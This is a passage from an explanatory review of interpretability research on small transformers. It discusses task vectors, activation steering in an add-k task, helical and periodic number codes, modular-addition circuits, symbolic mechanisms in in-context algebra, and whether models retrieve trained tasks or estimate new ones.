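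which they call the target offset. They also steered in the other direction, from the largest offset towards the smallest, by swapping the two vectors.

The paper doesn't specify whether the mixture replaces the attention output or is added to it, but replacement makes more sense. At β = 0 the target is the original offset, and adding t₁ to an activation that already represents k₁ would count that offset twice.

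Take the model with offsets 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the prompt "5, 6. 30, 31. 12, 13. 41, 42. 20,". Without steering, the answer is 21. With β = 1/3, the target offset is

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 10) = 4

so the model should answer 24. None of the examples in the prompt has a difference of 4, and neither of the two vectors in the mixture came from sequences with that offset.

For each value of β, Hong and colleagues scored the model's output against three possible answers, which in this example are 21 for the original offset, 30 for the "opposite" offset at the other end of the line, and 24 for the target. If the inserted vector had no effect, the model would still answer 21. If the model could recognise only the two vectors in the mixture, it might answer 21 for small β and then switch to 30. To answer 24, it must treat the mixture as an offset between the two.

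The output followed the target. Hong and colleagues report "high" top-1 accuracy and about 100% top-3 accuracy for the target at every value of β they considered. Top-1 accuracy is how often the model gives the target the highest score of all 100 tokens, and top-3 accuracy is how often the target is among the three highest.

This is much better evidence than the probes provide, because the examples in the prompt still show one offset while the inserted vector represents another. Once the second layer's attention output has been replaced, information about the examples can reach the answer only if the first layer already moved it to the last position. If that path had a strong effect, the model would tend to return to the original answer. Its answers match the inserted offset instead, so the second layer's attention output must largely determine which offset the model adds.

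Steering also tests how the offset vectors are spaced. If the spacing were logarithmic, the mixture at β = 1/3 would correspond to an offset of about 2, and we would not expect the model to answer 24. If the model reliably answered 24, that would mean the mixture is close enough to the vector for offset 4 that the second MLP responds to both in the same way.

### Near misses and top-3 accuracy

Top-3 accuracy is weaker evidence for this than top-1 accuracy. Suppose the target is 24 and the model ranks 23 first, 25 second and 24 third. Its answer, 23, is wrong, but it counts as a success under top-3 accuracy. A model that did this every time would have a top-3 accuracy of 100% and a top-1 accuracy of 0%.

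Top-3 accuracy is particularly lenient when there are few offsets. For the query 20, the four-offset model has learned only four answers: 21, 24, 27 and 30. If steering made the model rank these four above all other numbers, but in random order, the target 24 would still be in the top three 75% of the time. With 16 offsets, the same guessing would succeed about 19% of the time, so a score near 100% would be much stronger evidence that steering works. In describing the steering experiment, Hong and colleagues don't say how many offsets the model had.

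The top-1 figure is therefore the important one, but they describe it only as "high", which leaves unclear how often the model misses and by how much. In a similar experiment with points on circles, where the hidden parameter is the radius, they measured the squared difference between the output radius and the target radius. A similar measure would help with the add-k task. If the target is 24, an average error of 1 would suggest a slightly misplaced scale, while occasional answers of 21 or 30 would suggest that the model sometimes uses one of the two original offsets instead.

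Steering can also be tested only on queries whose target answer exists as a token. A query of 95 with a target offset of 10 would require the token 105, which doesn't exist. With 16 offsets the limit is tighter, because steering to 46 leaves only queries up to 53. Top-3 accuracy could be about 100% only if nearly all the queries had a target that exists, so Hong and colleagues must have restricted them in some way.

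### Did steering reach an offset the model had never seen?

The choice of β values matters a great deal. In the four-offset model, some values produce an offset from the training data and others produce a new one. Some produce a fractional offset, for which no correct token exists.

| β | Target offset, starting from 1 | Target answer for 20 | Offset in training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21 | Yes |
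| 1/9 | 2 | 22 | No |
| 1/3 | 4 | 24 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 5.5 | None | No |
| 2/3 | 7 | 27 | Yes |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | Yes |

In general, the target offset is 1 + 3β(K − 1). It is a whole number only if β is a multiple of 1/(3(K − 1)), and it is in the training data only if β is a multiple of 1/(K − 1). The usual choices of β are therefore awkward. With four offsets, steps of 0.1 would give whole-number targets only at the two ends. With 16 offsets, steps of 0.2 would give the whole-number targets 1, 10, 19, 28, 37 and 46, but all of these are in the training data.

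Hong and colleagues refer to "all considered values of β" without listing them. They also don't say whether any target was an offset absent from training, or whether they rounded targets that weren't whole numbers. The code might have shown this, but according to the summary it was not released.

If all the targets were in the training data, steering shows that the attention output controls the offset and that the task vectors are close to evenly spaced, but not that the model can use an offset as a number. During training, the second MLP often received vectors close to the one for offset 4 and learned to respond to them with x + 4. It will respond the same way to a mixture of two other vectors that falls in the same place, even if it has learned "add 1", "add 4", "add 7" and "add 10" as four separate rules.

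A target of 2 would be a harder test, because no training sequence has that offset. At β = 1/9, a model that has learned four separate rules would probably answer 21, since 1 is the nearest training offset, while a model that treats position along the line as a quantity would answer 22. Top-3 accuracy would also be more informative here, because a model that gave high scores only to 21, 24, 27 and 30 would not have 22 in its top three.

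Hong and colleagues conclude that moving along the line is "successful at interpolating values of k in the task space". The steering results support this in the sense that the model can reach offsets between the two used to steer it. Whether it can also reach offsets between those it was trained on depends on the values of β.

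## When does the hidden constant lie on a line, and when on a curve?

When Hong and colleagues trained a model on 32 offsets spaced 1 apart instead of 3 apart, the task vectors formed what they describe as a small helix, a curve that winds like a screw thread, with the odd offsets on one arc and the even offsets on another. The model reached about 90% accuracy on both training and test data, compared with about 100% with fewer offsets.

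The first two principal components explain 84.48% of the variance, and the first three explain about 96.1%. There is no separate figure for the first component, but it can explain at most about 73%, because the third explains about 11.6% and the second explains at least as much as the third. With fewer offsets, the first component explained more than 99.9%, so the new shape is more than a line with a slight bend. The vectors still vary mostly along a few of the available directions. If all 32 had been equally far from each other, three components would have explained less than 10% of the variance.

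The two arcs could affect which offsets the model confuses. Suppose, for illustration, that one component orders the offsets by size and explains 73% of the variance, while another only separates odd from even and explains 12%. If neighbouring offsets are 1 apart in the first direction, the variance is (32² − 1)/12, or about 85, in that direction and about 14 in the other, which puts the odd and even offsets about 7.5 apart. The vector for offset 4 is then only 2 away from those for 2 and 6, but more than 7 away from those for 3 and 5. A model with this arrangement would probably mistake 4 for 6 more often than for 5. Hong and colleagues give only the overall accuracy for this model, so it is unclear whether its wrong answers follow that pattern.

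### Which change bent the line?

Several things changed at once between the runs with 16 and 32 offsets, and any of them might have turned the line into a curve. The spacing between offsets fell from 3 to 1, and their range shrank from 1–46 to 1–32, assuming that the offsets again start at 1. The batch size rose from 500 to 2,000. Both models trained for 1,000 iterations, so the 32-offset model processed 2 million sequences instead of 500,000. The number of different additions to learn also rose, from 1,224 to 2,672.

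Researchers can easily change the batch size by itself. The range of the offsets, their spacing and their number are harder to separate, because the range equals the spacing times one less than the number of offsets. Any run that changes one of these three must change at least one other, so separating their effects takes several comparisons.

| New run | Compare with | What differs |
|---|---|---|
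| 16 offsets spaced 3, batch size 2,000 | The run with 16 offsets | Batch size |
| 32 offsets spaced 1, batch size 500 | The run with 32 offsets | Batch size |
| 16 offsets spaced 1, batch size 500 | The run with 16 offsets | Spacing and range |
| 16 offsets spaced 2, batch size 2,000 | The run with 32 offsets | Number and spacing, over nearly the same range |
| 32 offsets spaced 1, more iterations | The run with 32 offsets | Length of training |

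If 16 offsets spaced 1 apart still lie on a line, close spacing isn't enough to produce a curve. Training on 32 offsets spaced 3 apart would also be useful, but the largest offset would be 94, so with tokens only up to 99, the query could be at most 5. That run would need a larger vocabulary and a matching run with 16 offsets.

The run with a spacing of 2 would also clarify what the two arcs mean, because its offsets (1, 3, 5 and so on up to 31) are all odd. If the vectors still split into two arcs, with 1, 5 and 9 on one and 3, 7 and 11 on the other, then the model is separating neighbouring offsets, not odd from even. The earlier runs already show that mixing odd and even offsets isn't enough to produce the arcs, since the offsets 1, 4, 7 and 10 also alternate between odd and even but their vectors lay on one line.

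Longer training matters because a model with 90% accuracy may still be changing. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the order in which small transformers learn parts of an arithmetic task. The models added four numbers of up to three digits, with a separate token for each digit. They learned the thousands digit of the sum first and the units digit last, the opposite of the order taught in school. They did so even when the sums in the training data were reversed, so that the model had to give the units digit first.

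Zhao and colleagues argue that the model learns the most accessible correlations first. Only the leading digit of the sum is correlated with any single input digit. The model can predict a lower digit from the input digit in the same place only once it knows the carry into the next higher place. To test this, they replaced the thousands digit of each sum with a random one, and the error rates for the lower digits stayed close to chance.

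If the add-k models also learn rough size first, a partly trained model would represent an offset as about 5 before it could distinguish 4 from 5. Its task vectors might lie on a line early in training and split into odd and even arcs later. This is only an analogy, because Zhao and colleagues measured outputs rather than activations, and the add-k models use a single token for each number instead of separate digits. The order of learning also depends on the task. When the same kind of model multiplied a long number by a single digit, it learned the units digit early, in parallel with the leading digits. Task vectors from several points in training would show when the arcs appear in the add-k model.

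### Two ways to represent a difference

The shape of the offsets also depends on how the model represents the numbers in the prompt. Two simplified codes illustrate how this could work, though Hong and colleagues don't claim that their models use either one.

Suppose first that the embeddings lie along a line, so that the number n has the embedding nu + c, where u and c are fixed vectors. At the position of the answer y, the first attention head can attend to the input x and add the negative of its embedding:

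(yu + c) − (xu + c) = (y − x)u = ku

The pair "5, 9" gives 9u − 5u = 4u, and "3, 7" gives the same vector. The offsets therefore lie along u, evenly spaced and in order. After the second layer adds the offset to a query of 2, the stream holds 2u + 4u = 6u, plus the constant c.

The model still has to turn this position on the line into a token. Let s be the sum x + k. The unembedding can give each token n the score 2ns − n², taking the first term from su and the second from c. This score equals s² − (n − s)², so it is highest when n = s. If s is 6, the tokens 5, 6 and 7 get scores of 35, 36 and 35. The correct token scores only 1 higher than its neighbors, and an error of more than 0.5 in s changes the answer.

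This suggests why closely spaced offsets might not stay on a line. With offsets 3 apart, a model only has to choose among answers 3 apart, so it can tolerate an error of up to 1.5. With offsets 1 apart, it can tolerate only 0.5. Putting odd and even offsets on separate arcs would double the distance between neighbours on each arc, so the model would need less precision along the arc. If this explanation is right, the run with 16 offsets spaced 1 apart should also show two arcs.

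Now suppose that the embeddings are periodic. With a period of T, let ω = 360°/T and give the number n the embedding (cos ωn, sin ωn), a point on a circle. The offset then follows from two identities:

cos ω(y − x) = cos ωy cos ωx + sin ωy sin ωx

sin ω(y − x) = sin ωy cos ωx − cos ωy sin ωx

With a period of 12, each number is 30° further round the circle than the one before. For the pair "5, 9", the angles are 150° and 270°. The first identity gives (0 × −0.87) + (−1 × 0.5) = −0.5, and the second gives (−1 × −0.87) − (0 × 0.5) = 0.87. The result, (−0.5, 0.87), is the point at 120°, the position of the number 4. The pair "3, 7" gives the same point, as does every other pair with an offset of 4.

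Unlike the line, this code requires the model to multiply parts of one embedding by parts of the other. Subtracting the embeddings gives (0.87, −1.5) for "5, 9" and (−0.87, −1.5) for "3, 7". The two results have the same length but different directions. Over a full set of inputs the directions cancel, and the average contains no information about the offset. An MLP can compute the products approximately, since ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4 and its non-linear function can imitate squares. The model would then need more products to add the offset to the query, because

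cos ω(x + k) = cos ωx cos ωk − sin ωx sin ωk

Offsets that differ by a full period also share a point on a circle, as 1 and 13 do when the period is 12. To tell 32 offsets apart, a model would need a period of at least 32, or several shorter ones. For example, periods of 5 and 7 together distinguish up to 35 consecutive numbers, because no two of them have the same remainders when divided by 5 and by 7.

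A line and a circle can be hard to tell apart, because a short arc of a large circle is nearly straight. The 99.9% figure for 16 offsets limits how much the arc could curve. If 16 evenly spaced vectors lie on an arc of about 13°, the bend accounts for 0.1% of their variance. The offsets run from 1 to 46, so at that curvature a full circle would have a period of about 1,200, roughly twelve times the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A circle with a much shorter period would curve too much to fit the 16 vectors.

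A helix combines the two codes, with a line along its length and a circle across it. A circle with a period of 2 places all even offsets at one point and all odd offsets at the opposite point, so adding the line gives two parallel straight rows. The arcs that Hong and colleagues describe are curved, so the line and this circle can't fully account for their shape. They compare the shape with the way pretrained language models encode numbers, such as the helix in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), but the comparison is based on how the plots look.

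A curve also makes steering harder to interpret. A mixture of the vectors for offsets 1 and 32 would lie on the straight line between them, which starts on the odd arc, ends on the even arc and may pass through a region that the model never uses. *Manifold steering*, a demonstration by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, shows this problem with days of the week. Steering in a straight line cut across the curve and led the model to predict tokens that weren't days. To test whether the add-k model uses its arcs, researchers could move the vector along one of them, for example from offset 3 through 5 to 7, and check whether the model's answers change to match.

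### Modular addition and its competing solutions

Small transformers had already learned periodic codes on modular addition, in which a model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Hours on a clock add this way, since 9 + 5 gives 2. These numbers wrap around, so a circle is a natural way to arrange them. The vocabulary in the add-k task stops at 99 instead of wrapping around, so wrapping can't explain the helix.

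According to Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues' summary of earlier work, small transformers trained on modular arithmetic first memorise the training data and only later settle on a general solution with periodic embeddings. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described the circuit one transformer had learned for the task. The same year, Zhong and colleagues argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can learn either that circuit, which they called the Clock, or a different one, which they called the Pizza.

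The Clock adds two angles by multiplying sines and cosines, much like the identities above. The Pizza instead starts from the average of the two numbers' vectors. On a circle with a period of 12, the average of the points for 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the average for 0 and 4, which have the same sum. 8 and 8 also add up to 4 after the wrap-around, but the average of their points lies in the opposite direction. The averages for all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and later layers can compute the sum from that line. But if the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, their average is the centre, which doesn't identify the sum.

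According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Zhong and colleagues adapted Nanda and colleagues' transformer so that its attention could vary between uniform and learned weights. Uniform attention weights the two numbers equally, which produces the average that the Pizza circuit requires. Zhong and colleagues also proposed measures to tell the two circuits apart.

Later work disputes that the circuits are really different. In a 2025 study, also described in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, McCracken and colleagues argue that MLPs and transformers both converge on one general algorithm. It approximates the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets periods of 5 and 7 together identify a number. Each part of the network narrows down the answer using one period, and the number of periods needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.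 They also found that simple sums of sines and cosines fit the first-layer neurons best and that products were needed only in later layers, which conflicts with Nanda and colleagues' interpretation.

Two networks trained on modular addition can use the same periods but combine them differently, so whether the task has one solution or two depends partly on how much detail the description includes. The add-k task may also have several solutions, only some of which place the offsets on a line.

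Whether a model ends up with a line or a curve could depend on how long it trains. *Learning to grok* (2024) trained small transformers on in-context modular arithmetic, with two hidden coefficients in each sequence, for 200,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. That is about 400 times as many sequences as the add-k models with up to 16 offsets were trained on. In modular addition, the periodic solution appears only late in training, so the shape of the add-k task vectors after 1,000 iterations may not be final. This could be true even of the models with fewer offsets, which already answer almost every test prompt correctly, because a model's activations can keep changing after its accuracy stops improving.

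### Circles and rectangles

Hong and colleagues also trained two-layer models on tasks where the hidden parameter is continuous. In the circle task, each sequence consists of points on a circle centred at the origin, and the model predicts the next point. The hidden parameter is the radius, which is between 1 and 4. The points move either clockwise or counterclockwise throughout a sequence. The step length changes, but each length repeats two, three or four times in a row, so the model can predict some of the steps.

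They trained models on 16, 32 and 64 radii, using 200,000 sequences in total. The task vector for a radius is an average over 100 sequences at the middle position. To see what shape the task vectors form, they computed them for 24 evenly spaced radii. They had drawn the training radii at random from the same interval, so almost none of the 24 would have been in the training data.

In the rectangle task, the points move around a rectangle centred at the origin, and the lengths of its two sides are the hidden parameters. Each sequence has 15 points, with 5 on each edge. Hong and colleagues trained on 32 combinations of side lengths and computed task vectors for a grid of 64.

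| Task | Hidden parameters | Tasks in training | Components counted | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-k, spacing 3 | 1 | 4, 8 or 16 | 1 | More than 99.9% in each case |
| Add-k, spacing 1 | 1 | 32 | 2 | 84.48% |
| Add-k, spacing 1 | 1 | 32 | 3 | About 96.1% |
| Circles, clockwise | 1 | 16 | 2 | 97.05% |
| Circles, clockwise | 1 | 32 | 2 | 96.44% |
| Circles, clockwise | 1 | 64 | 2 | 93.68% |
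| Rectangles, clockwise | 2 | 32 | 2 | 91.97% |

The number of components can differ from the number of hidden parameters. As the radius increases smoothly, the task vector moves along a single path. The radii appear in order along this path. If the path bends, describing it takes two components, even though the position along it depends on only one number. With rectangles, the two side lengths can change independently, so the task vectors form a surface. If the surface is nearly flat, two components are enough to describe it too.

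The variance explained for circles falls by 3.4 percentage points as the number of training radii rises from 16 to 64, but this may be an accident of the particular runs. Hong and colleagues report two figures for clockwise circles with 32 training radii, 96.44% in the main text and 93.55% in the appendix, and don't explain the difference, which is almost as large as the fall. If the fall is real, it looks like a milder version of what happened with 32 offsets, and it would be a cleaner comparison because the range of radii stays the same.

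The task vectors depend on the direction of travel as well as the radius. In the model trained on 32 radii, the vectors for clockwise and counterclockwise sequences lie on two separate curves. Two components explain 93.55% of the variance for the clockwise vectors, 96.32% for the counterclockwise vectors and 89.1% for both together.

Some of this structure could come from the inputs alone. Every circle sequence starts in the upper-right quarter of the plane. By the middle of a clockwise sequence, the point has moved about a quarter of the way round on average, so the average point at that position is at the lower right, at a distance from the origin proportional to the radius. For counterclockwise sequences, it is at the upper left. Averaging the raw points without a model would give two straight rays, one for each direction, with the radii in order. The order of the radii and the separation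 between directions are therefore weak evidence that the model has worked out a radius. The bend is more interesting because the raw averages don't have one.

Steering is better evidence. Hong and colleagues steered between the smallest and largest radii, as they had between offsets. On average, the distance of the model's next point from the origin was closer to the target radius than to either extreme. The inserted activation therefore controls the size of the path the model continues, but it might do so without representing the radius as a separate quantity. A model can continue a circle by rotating the last point by the right angle, which keeps the distance from the origin the same. An activation that carries a scaled copy of the last point could therefore produce the same steering result.

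### When symbols change their meaning

The line and circle codes both start from embeddings that place numbers in some order. It doesn't matter which token stands for which number, because all embeddings start out random. The model would learn just as well if researchers swapped the tokens for 5 and 80 throughout the training data. But each token has to stand for the same number in every sequence, or training can't give it a fixed place on a line or circle.

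*In-Context Algebra* removes this condition by reassigning the tokens for every sequence. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues trained models on groups with up to ten elements. Some were cyclic groups, which work like clocks with 3 to 10 hours. Others were dihedral groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a triangle, square or pentagon. In a dihedral group, ab and ba may be different. Each sequence contained 200 facts such as "ab = c" from one or more groups, written with 16 symbols.

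The main model has eight heads per layer and a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide. Its accuracy was almost perfect even on queries for which neither "ab" nor "ba" had appeared before, and it did as well on eight-element groups that weren't in the training data. Accuracy was 96.9% with a stream of 512 numbers, but only 13.3%, close to guessing, with 128, the width used in the add-k models.

Besides copying from an identical fact, the model learned to copy from a fact with the symbols reversed. The head that does most of the copying does this too, but with a weaker effect on the probability of the correct answer, 0.48 on average. It copies even when the reversed fact has a different answer, which is often the case in dihedral groups. In those groups, the token that the head favoured most matched the token it attended to 97% of the time but was correct only 32.5% of the time.

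The model uses two heads to handle the identity, the element that acts like zero. One head raises the scores of both symbols in the query, since if one is the identity, the other must be the answer. The second head lowers the score of the symbol that earlier facts have shown to be the identity. For example, if "dc = c" has appeared and the query is "dp =", the first head favours d and p, and the second rules out d, leaving p as the answer.

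The first of these steps appears in a PCA of the last layer's attention output, where the leading component separates queries that contain the identity from queries that don't. When Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues added a vector in this direction on ordinary queries, the model answered with one of the two query symbols 99.2% of the time. They could also influence which one it gave by adding a false fact suggesting that one of the symbols was the identity. The model then answered with the other symbol, 96.1% of the time when the false fact was about the left symbol and 79.6% when it was about the right.

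In the third mechanism, the model tracks which symbols belong to the same group, then rules out those that can't be the answer. In a group, ab and ac are different if b and c are different, so once "ac = f" has appeared, f can't be the answer to "ab =". To test this, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues looked for a 16-dimensional subspace of the last layer's attention output that carried the set of candidate symbols. When they patched only that subspace from one sequence into another, the model gave the expected answer 99.8% of the time.

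They conclude that models develop these symbolic mechanisms instead of geometric ones when tokens have no fixed meaning. The embeddings can't contain a periodic code for the elements, but the model could still build one while reading. Once it has read enough facts about a ten-element group, its later layers could place the ten symbols around a circle in the right order and then add angles.

The model's mistakes are good evidence against a complete circle. With one, the model could combine any two elements of a cyclic group, whichever facts it had used to work out their positions. Yet its accuracy was only about 60% on queries that require chaining several facts, and fell to 40% when the sequence contained 200 facts. The model also did well on structures that aren't groups, as long as elimination was enough to find the answer. This fits a general rule for excluding symbols better than it fits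 a circular code.

The mechanisms they tested also account for most of what the model gets right. On queries that can't be answered by copying, simple programs for the identity rule, elimination and chaining solve a combined 84.7%, averaged across sequence lengths, compared with 87.3% for the model. This leaves little for a hidden circular code to explain, but it doesn't rule one out, because the model could reach some of the same answers in another way. To test for one directly, researchers could arrange the activations for each symbol late in a sequence by the element the symbol stands for, and check whether they form a circle.

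Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues could control the model's answers through one direction and a 16-dimensional subspace, so its activations still have a useful geometry. But these represent whether the identity is present and which symbols are possible answers. Neither is a quantity like an offset, which has a size and can be halfway between two other offsets.

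## Has the model inferred a number, or recognised one of its training tasks?

A model trained to add 1, 4, 7 or 10 could get its answers in two ways. It could estimate k from the difference within each pair, then add k to the query. Or it could use the examples to identify which of its four training tasks it has been given, then apply a rule it learned for that task alone. The second way is called task retrieval.

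A model that infers the offset and one that recognises a training task would give the same answers on the four trained offsets. For example, both would answer 6 to "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,". To distinguish them, we need to test an offset that the model never trained on, such as 5, which gives the prompt "5, 10. 3, 8. 1, 6. 2,".

| Model's answer | Offset it matches | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
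| 7 | 5 | The model did more than pick from a list |
| 6 | 4 | It picked the nearest trained offset |
| 3, 9 or 12 | 1, 7 or 10 | It picked another trained offset |
| Any other number | None of these | The prompt broke whatever method it uses |

The main text of *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* doesn't describe a test of this kind. The steering experiment can't substitute for one, because steering inserts an offset directly, so the model doesn't have to infer it from examples.

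An answer of 7 would be strong evidence against a list, since nothing in training rewarded it. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret. Training never paired 5 with 10, so the model's first layer might fail to compute the difference even if its second layer could have added 5 correctly. The offsets 1, 4, 7 and 10 also all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so every answer the model has learned for the query 2 is a multiple of 3. A model that relied on this pattern would not answer 7.

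Researchers could improve the test by training on offsets of 1, 4 and 10 and testing on 7, which keeps the pattern of remainders. They could also mix trained offsets in one prompt, as in "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 8. 2,", where the differences are 4, 4 and 7. If the vectors for the offsets are evenly spaced along a line and the second layer weights the three examples equally, their average falls where the vector for 5 would be. A model that estimates k would then answer 7, while one that picks a trained offset would answer 6 or 9. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that task vectors form in roughly this way, as linear combinations of the examples in the prompt.

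### Four tasks with a hidden value

Yan and colleagues studied whether small transformers retrieve or estimate a hidden value, using four tasks other than add-k. Each task has its own kind of hidden value, which comes from a finite training set.

| Task | Hidden value | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | The probabilities of the six faces | Independent rolls of that die |
| Linear regression | Six weights | Inputs of six numbers, each followed by their weighted sum plus noise |
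| Markov chain | The probability of each next symbol, given the current one | Symbols from a set of six |
| Brackets | A balanced string of 20 brackets | Random symbols, with the brackets planted among them in order |

The models for dice, Markov chains and brackets have six layers, two heads per layer, and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. The regression model has 16 layers.

In the first three tasks, evidence about the hidden value builds up slowly. One roll of a die, for example, gives little information about it. Researchers can therefore examine the activations while the hidden value is still uncertain. The add-k task hardly allows this, because one example is enough to determine the offset.

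### Task vectors as limits of averages

Let hₜ be the residual stream at position t in some layer, and let z be the number of the training task that generated the sequence. Yan and colleagues define the task vector for task j as

θⱼ = lim (t → ∞) of E[hₜ | z = j] − E[hₜ]

The first term is the average activation over sequences from task j, and the second is the average over all sequences. Subtracting the second removes what the tasks have in common and, when the tasks are equally likely, makes the task vectors sum to zero. The limit matters because early in a sequence the model may not yet have inferred the task.

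Anyone can compute such averages, but they describe the model well only if its activations have certain properties. Yan and colleagues list four:

- P0, long-context stability: late in a sequence, the activation depends almost entirely on the task and the current token. Two long runs of the same die that end on the same roll should give nearly the same vector.
- P1, decoupling: the task and the current token make separate contributions, which add up. The activation is then an overall mean, plus a task vector, plus a vector for the token.
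- P2, interpolation: while the context is still short, a weighted average of the task vectors takes the place of the single task vector. The weights are never negative, and they sum to 1.
- P3, posterior alignment: these weights are approximately the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to each task after the tokens so far.

P3 is the strongest because it implies P2 and, once the context is long enough to identify the task, also P1 and P0.

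To see what P3 requires, suppose that a model trains on three dice, which roll a six with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Let their task vectors be (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 0). Before the first roll, each die has a probability of one third, and the weighted average of the vectors is (0, 0). If the first roll is a six, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by that die's chance of a six and rescales the results to sum to 1. The new probabilities are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625, so the mixture is

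0.125 × (−1, 1) + 0.25 × (−1, −1) + 0.625 × (2, 0) = (0.875, −0.125)

After a second six, the probabilities are about 0.03, 0.13 and 0.83, and the mixture moves to (1.5, −0.1), closer to the vector for the third die. The same probabilities also give the prediction for the next roll. After one six, the chance of another is (0.125 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.2) + (0.625 × 0.5), or 0.375.

Now suppose the model sees rolls from a new die that always lands on six. As the sixes continue, the weight on the third die approaches 1, but the predicted chance of a six never exceeds 0.5, because no die on the list rolls a six more often than that. A model that estimated the new die's probabilities from its rolls would raise its prediction further. If every possible set of probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the best prediction after n sixes in t rolls is (n + 1)/(t + 6). After 100 sixes in a row, this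 is 101/106, or about 0.95. Yan and colleagues call this second mode "extrapolative task learning", and it corresponds to answering 7 in the add-k test.

### What a line can and can't represent

The three dice vectors form a triangle, so every set of weights gives a different point. But if the vectors for offsets 1, 4 and 7 are evenly spaced on a line, certainty about 4 gives the same point as an even split between 1 and 7. The line that Hong and colleagues found therefore can't hold a separate probability for each offset.

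The add-k model rarely has to represent doubt about k, because the offset is uncertain only during the first pair. After that, one offset has a probability of 1. The line is therefore consistent with a model that estimates k and with one that picks k from a list.

The point one third of the way from the vector for 4 to the vector for 7 could represent an offset of 5, or a probability of two thirds for 4 and one third for 7. With a query of 2, the model would answer 7 under the first reading, and either 6 or 9 under the second, with 6 twice as likely. Which reading is correct depends on how the second MLP responds to that point, and can't be determined from the shape of the task vectors.

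### Results on trained tasks

Yan and colleagues first tested P0 to P3 on models trained on three tasks each. In support of P0, they found that the task and the current input explained more than 91% of the variation in the activations at the end of the sequence, in every layer they report for dice, regression and Markov chains.

P1 held in most layers but failed late in the Markov-chain model. In that model's last two layers, particular combinations of task and token accounted for 42% and 51% of the variation that the two explained. Yan and colleagues traced this to the model's prediction for the next symbol, which takes up more of the residual stream in later layers. Something similar should happen in the add-k model, where the query and the offset can remain separate after the second layer's attention, but the next MLP has to combine them into one answer.

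The weighted averages in P2 fitted the activations closely, again except in the last layers of the Markov-chain model. The weights followed the Bayesian probabilities as the context grew. In a middle layer of the Markov-chain model, the most probable task had the largest weight at essentially every position tested. When random vectors replaced the task vectors, this happened only 72% of the time.

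They then tested whether the model uses these weights. At each position, they replaced the mixture of task vectors with a randomly chosen mixture and compared the output with the prediction that the new weights imply. In the Markov-chain model, the KL divergence between the two (zero when the distributions are identical) fell from 0.23 to 0.06. For dice it fell from 0.11 to 0.03, and the typical error in regression fell from 2.8 to 1.1. When they gave the vectors the wrong task labels or rotated them within the same plane, the divergence in the Markov-chain model was still 0.14 to 0.20, so the individual vectors matter as well as the plane they lie in.

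A blend of the tasks also matched the outputs better than a rule that picks the single most probable task. These models do choose from a list of tasks, but they can combine several of them. Since all the target mixtures consisted of trained tasks, this experiment doesn't show what happens with a new task.

The match with Bayes' rule may also depend on the list of tasks being short. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, trained transformers on about 12,000 related tasks for which they could compute the exact Bayesian prediction. The models matched it at the start of a sequence, departed from it after a few tokens, when many tasks were still possible, and then moved closer again. Larger models showed the same pattern. Tracking three tasks requires only two independent weights, but tracking 12,000 would require thousands, more than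 a small residual stream can hold separately. This limit matters less for the add-k models, which have far fewer tasks and only one ambiguous pair.

### New tasks use a different part of the activations

To see when a model goes beyond its training tasks, Yan and colleagues varied the number of tasks. Three main tasks supplied 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the other 10%. The models' predictions were closer to retrieval when there were few minor tasks, but closer to estimation when there were many and the models had trained for long enough. In the second case, the models also did better on tasks outside the training set.

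Adding minor tasks also reduces the data for each one, because their total share stays at 10%. When Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per minor task fixed, the model no longer changed to estimation over the range they could test. Widening the residual stream only delayed the change. The cause so far appears to be too little data on each task, rather than too little room to store them all.

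By that measure, the add-k models are well inside the range where retrieval should dominate. The dice model trains on 3.84 million sequences (30,000 batches of 128). With 1,024 minor tasks, each gets about 375 sequences. The add-k models see far more, about 125,000 sequences per offset with four offsets and about 31,000 with 16. The comparison is rough because all offsets use addition, and learning that once may be easier than learning each offset separately, whereas learning one die doesn't help in a similar way with the next.

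In the models with many minor tasks, the activations for new tasks lay almost entirely outside the plane of the three main task vectors. This is weak evidence by itself, since a random direction in a 128-dimensional space is also nearly at right angles to any given plane. But early in training the overlap was high, and it fell only as the models learned to handle new tasks.

Removing parts of the activations gives better evidence. In one run, Yan and colleagues removed the plane of the main task vectors. In another, they removed a few directions perpendicular to that plane, which they found by searching for the ones that mattered most on minor tasks. The table gives the share of the benefit from context that the model lost in each run.

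| Task | Task-vector plane removed: main tasks | Task-vector plane removed: new tasks | Other directions removed: main tasks | Other directions removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chain | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

A loss above 100% means the model did worse than it would have without any context. Each removal damaged one ability and left the other mostly intact, which is good evidence that the models use separate parts of their activations for the two. Removing random directions caused a loss of at most 3%, but this is an easy baseline to beat because Yan and colleagues had selected the other directions for their effect. They acknowledge that they can't explain how the models turn the information in those selected directions into a prediction.

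They do prove that new tasks can't always lie in the space spanned by the task vectors. Three task vectors that sum to zero span at most a plane. A six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary independently, since the sixth must bring the total to 1. A model that handles every die must keep many different predictions apart, and the proof shows that a space with too few dimensions can't hold enough well-separated points.

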